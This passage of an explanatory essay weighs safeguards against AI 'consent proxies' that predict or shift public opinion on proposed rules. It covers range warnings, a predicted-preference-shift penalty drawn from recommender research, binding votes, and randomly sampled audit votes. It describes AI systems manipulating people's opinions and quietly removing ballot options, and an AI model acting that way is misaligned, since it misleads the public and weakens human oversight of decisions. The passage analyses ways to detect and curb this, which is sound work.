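A warning that gives a range, such as "between 48% and 72%", might work better than the label "AI-generated" alone, because it shows readers that there may not be a majority. An experiment could compare a bare figure with the same figure with a warning. If the figure moves opinion by 3 points and the warning halves that effect, detecting the improvement would take about 17,400 people per group. Disclosure does not correct drift, and a warning based on old errors can become out of date.

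Developers could instead train a system to avoid changing people's opinions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for recommenders, which choose what content to show people. The researchers use records of past behaviour to train a model that predicts how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They compare the predicted changes with changes they consider safe, such as those that would happen without the recommender. During training, they penalise the recommender if the two differ too much.

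Applied to consensus statements, a simple version of the score would be

predicted endorsement − w × predicted shift in opinion

where w is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one statement has a predicted endorsement of 80% but would shift opinion by 10 points, and another has 76% and would shift it by 2. With w at 1, they score 70 and 74, so the system picks the less popular statement.

The penalty can catch a problem before anybody reads the statement, which surveys and experiments on the public can't do. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept simulated users engaged, but they did not test a consent proxy. If the model of users fails to predict an influence, the penalty misses it. The penalty may also discourage a statement that changes minds with good arguments, and deciding which shifts are safe reopens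 the dispute over whose preferences should count. A developer using this penalty would still need an experiment with real people to check the predicted shifts.

### A vote that binds

The most direct safeguard is to let the proxy propose rules and have people decide on them in a binding vote. This catches both initial error and drift up to the day of the vote. In Town A, only 50% accepted the rule, so it would not have won a majority.

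In Town B, the same vote would have passed the rule with 60%, because a vote counts opinions whatever produced them. A vote also covers only the options on the ballot, and a proxy may already have removed others, as the Habermas Machine did. Keeping predictions secret until after the vote would limit their influence on opinions, but it would not stop a proxy from removing options.

A proxy would be pointless if people had to vote on every decision, but a council could put a random sample of its decisions to a vote. If the council held votes only when the prediction was close to 50%, it would never discover the cases where the model was confident and wrong. Suppose the proxy approved 200 rules, the council put 20 of them, chosen at random, to a vote, and residents rejected 3. The council would estimate that residents would reject 15% of the approved rules, but with so few votes, the true share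 could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.
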